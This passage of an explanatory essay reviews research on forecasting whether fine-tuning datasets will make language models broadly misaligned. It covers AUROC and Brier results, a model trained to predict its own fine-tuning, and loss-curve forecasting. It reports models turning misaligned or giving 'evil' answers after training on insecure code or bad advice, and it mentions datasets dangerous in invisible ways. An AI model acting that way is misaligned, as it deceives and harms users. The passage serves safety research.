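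The test used the five most capable models, and datasets that had played no part in developing the forecasting methods. The failure appeared in only about 22% of the test cases, so someone who knew nothing about emergent misalignment could be right about 78% of the time by always answering "no". To avoid rewarding this, Chen and colleagues used AUROC, which measures how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5.

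| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model that will be fine-tuned | 0.448 |
| 17 leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model before training on the task | 0.553 |
| The same model, trained on past results | 0.682 |
| Four measurements combined by a formula | 0.801 |

The leading models did about as well here as Claude did at ordering spillovers, though the two tests compare different kinds of pairs. All of them could read 100 of the training examples, so lack of access to the data does not explain their poor results. The low score for self-prediction is harder to interpret, because the models being fine-tuned were weaker than the other forecasters and may be worse at forecasting in general.

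In the best method, a language model searched the dataset and wrote a short report on its flaws. A model then used the report to score how coherently the data pushed towards each failure. A formula forecast each failure from its score, how often it had appeared in past experiments, how often the original model already gave the bad answer, and the highest score for any failure. In practice, the formula relied almost entirely on the two scores, especially the highest score. A dataset that pushes strongly towards sycophancy is therefore also a warning about deception, and judging how bad the data was overall helped more than matching its particular flaw to a particular failure.

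Forecasts can rank cases well and still give them inaccurate probabilities. The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of the probabilities by averaging (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the failure appeared and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Forecasting 22% for every case would score 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. The formula scored 0.134, a modest improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four measurements but not the formula, ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than forecasting 22% for every case.

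Reading the data worked well here, whereas Hunter and colleagues got their best forecasts by training other models. This may be partly because the datasets here ranged from entirely harmless to entirely bad, so reading them revealed more. The formula also did better than the forecaster did when given the results of weaker models trained on the same data. Weaker models can be a poor guide to stronger ones. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans suggests that insecure code affects strong models more reliably because they better understand why secretly supplying it is wrong.

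Chen and colleagues also used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training conversations. This usually reduced bad answers to the multiple-choice questions. In longer simulated conversations, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The method starts with a reading of the data, so it would face a much harder test on a dataset that is dangerous in a way no reader can see, such as numbers written by a model with an unusual preference.

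### Training a model to predict its own fine-tuning

Past results helped the open model in this test, so a model might also be able to learn to predict the effects of its own fine-tuning in more detail. In a preliminary attempt to teach this, researchers showed a model a few examples from a dataset, followed by a question on another subject, and trained it to give the answer it would give after fine-tuning on the whole dataset.

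The extra training is meant to make a model that sees examples in its input behave like a model fine-tuned on them. Without it, the two can behave differently. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may become broadly misaligned, but a model that only sees the code in its input usually does not.

The researchers used 100 kinds of bad advice, on subjects such as careers and finance. They trained the model on pairs drawn from 50 subjects and kept the other 50 for testing. A judge rated how evil the answers were, and the researchers compared the predicted ratings with those of models that had been fine-tuned. The predictions beat every simpler method for a model with four billion weights, but for one with half a billion they were worse than forecasts that ignored one of the two subjects. The choice of training subject hardly affected the small model's answers, so there was little effect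 to predict.

This success is limited, because after seeing a few cases it is easy to predict that bad advice on one subject will lead to bad advice on another, and a person might do as well as the method. The researchers therefore tested the method on trivial preferences, and it again did better than the simpler ones. But the links it found were still fairly natural, such as from wanting to be an artist to dealing with stress through creative activities.

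In one example, fine-tuning a model on the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or Russia changed its answers about international conflict. Before fine-tuning, the model named Ukraine as the country that suffers most from aggression and Russia as the aggressor. Afterwards, it named Poland and Germany. The model trained to make forecasts predicted Belgium and Montenegro, so it was right that the answers would change but wrong about both countries.

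The researchers wanted to test the method on results that would surprise a person. They tried to reproduce many such results, including the effects of harmless biographical facts and the failure to learn facts in reverse. None appeared in models of up to 14 billion weights, perhaps because the models were too small. Nobody therefore knows whether the method can predict surprising results, which are the ones people most need it to predict.

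### Forecasting the loss instead of the behaviour

Language models are much better at a related task, predicting the rest of a training run's progress curve from the first 20%. For *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The forecaster also saw each run's settings, a description and some of the code.

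A forecast's skill is its improvement over a simple baseline, which is to assume that the curve stays at its last value. A skill of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means a perfect forecast. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model had a skill of 0.66, so its errors were about a third as large as the baseline's. The best curve-fitting program, which had no information about the experiment, reached 0.62. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program 0.13.

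Part of this success comes from knowing how training works. In one set of runs, the researchers made a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the visible part of the curve did not show its effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and ranked all 36 pairs of runs correctly. Predicting that whichever run was ahead would stay ahead was right for 46% of pairs. Using results from related runs also cut the error on loss curves by 39%. However, no method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

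Loss is easier to predict than behaviour, partly because the forecaster sees how the run began. More fundamentally, all the candidate rules fit the training data, so a network that learns "first bit" and one that learns "second bit" can have identical loss curves. A model's loss on insecure code can also fall smoothly whether or not the model becomes misaligned in other conversations. Being good at reading loss curves can help a developer decide which runs to stop, but it does not help them choose between rules that fit equally well.

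### People as forecasters

I found no study that scores people's forecasts across many fine-tuning datasets, though one may exist. The survey conducted before the emergent misalignment findings were published asked people about only one result, and the larger tests scored only forecasts made by language models and formulas.

Language models may be a reasonable substitute for human forecasters. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models matched or exceeded people at forecasting, including forecasts about the results of AI research. But predicting which of two research ideas will score higher is a different task from predicting how a model will behave on subjects missing from its training data. Language models could also do better than the people in the original survey, because a leading model of 2026 was probably trained on a good deal of writing about emergent misalignment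 that those people could not have read. Or they could do worse than a researcher who has fine-tuned hundreds of models and may have noticed patterns that nobody has written down.

A direct comparison would take little work, since Chen and colleagues have released their questions and the correct answers. The test set has 426 cases. Researchers could give people the same 100 training examples that the language models saw, then ask each person which rule they expected the model to learn and how simple that rule seemed. This would show whether forecasts based on simplicity were the ones that came true, which neither the survey nor the tests of language models can establish.
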